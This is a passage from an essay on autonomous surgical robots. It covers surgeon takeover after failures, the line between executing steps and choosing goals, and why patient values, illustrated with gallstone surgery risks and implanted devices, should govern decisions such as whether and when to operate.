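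Stopping the robot is not always enough to keep the patient safe. If the patient is bleeding, the surgeon has to take over quickly and operate by hand, which will be harder for one who has mostly watched robots. The rabbit experiment provides little evidence about how well surgeons would do this, because 34 seconds is too short for anyone's attention to fade. To find out, researchers would need to stage failures late in long operations, on simulators or animals, and measure how well surgeons respond.

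### Carrying out a step and choosing the goal

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that an international technical report on medical equipment divides autonomy into generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The gallbladder robot executes and monitors steps toward a goal people have chosen. It does not decide whether the patient should have the operation, how much risk is acceptable, or when to abandon the plan.

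Many people think decisions such as whether to operate should stay with humans however good computers become, because they depend on what the patient values. Suppose a woman with gallstones has a 30 percent chance of another painful attack if she does nothing. Surgery would prevent it but carries a 2 percent chance of a serious complication. If nothing else matters to her, she should have the operation as long as she considers the complication less than 15 times as bad as the attack. A robot that halved the risk of complications would raise that figure to 30. The lower risk is a good reason for some patients to change their minds, but it doesn't determine how bad a complication would be for this patient.

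This shows that a record of accurate cutting does not qualify a computer to choose the goal of an operation, but it doesn't show that a surgeon should choose it. Surgeons can misjudge what patients want, and a computer that asked good questions and explained the odds clearly might help patients decide better. The argument from values supports the patient's authority to choose, and supports the surgeon's only to the extent that the patient relies on the surgeon's judgment.

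Patients can also consent to automatic decisions in advance, as they do when they set the glucose target on an insulin pump. Gumbs and colleagues point out that implanted defibrillators detect a dangerous heart rhythm and act on it with no clinician involved. A doctor could not respond fast enough, and almost everyone who agrees to the implant wants the shock. A patient who is dying may no longer want shocks and can ask a doctor to switch them off.

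It is hard to settle in advance when to abandon an operation, because the surgeon may find something nobody discussed with the patient, who is now unconscious and can't be asked. Suppose inflammation hides the bile duct during gallbladder surgery. The surgeon can continue, open the abdomen, or remove only part of the gallbladder, which may leave the patient needing another operation. A computer might estimate the chance of injury better than the surgeon, and it would then make sense to use its estimate. But someone still has to judge whether this patient would rather accept that risk now or face a second operation. A computer could in principle follow her instructions if she discussed that choice beforehand. Otherwise, a low rate of surgical errors is no evidence that it would choose as she would.
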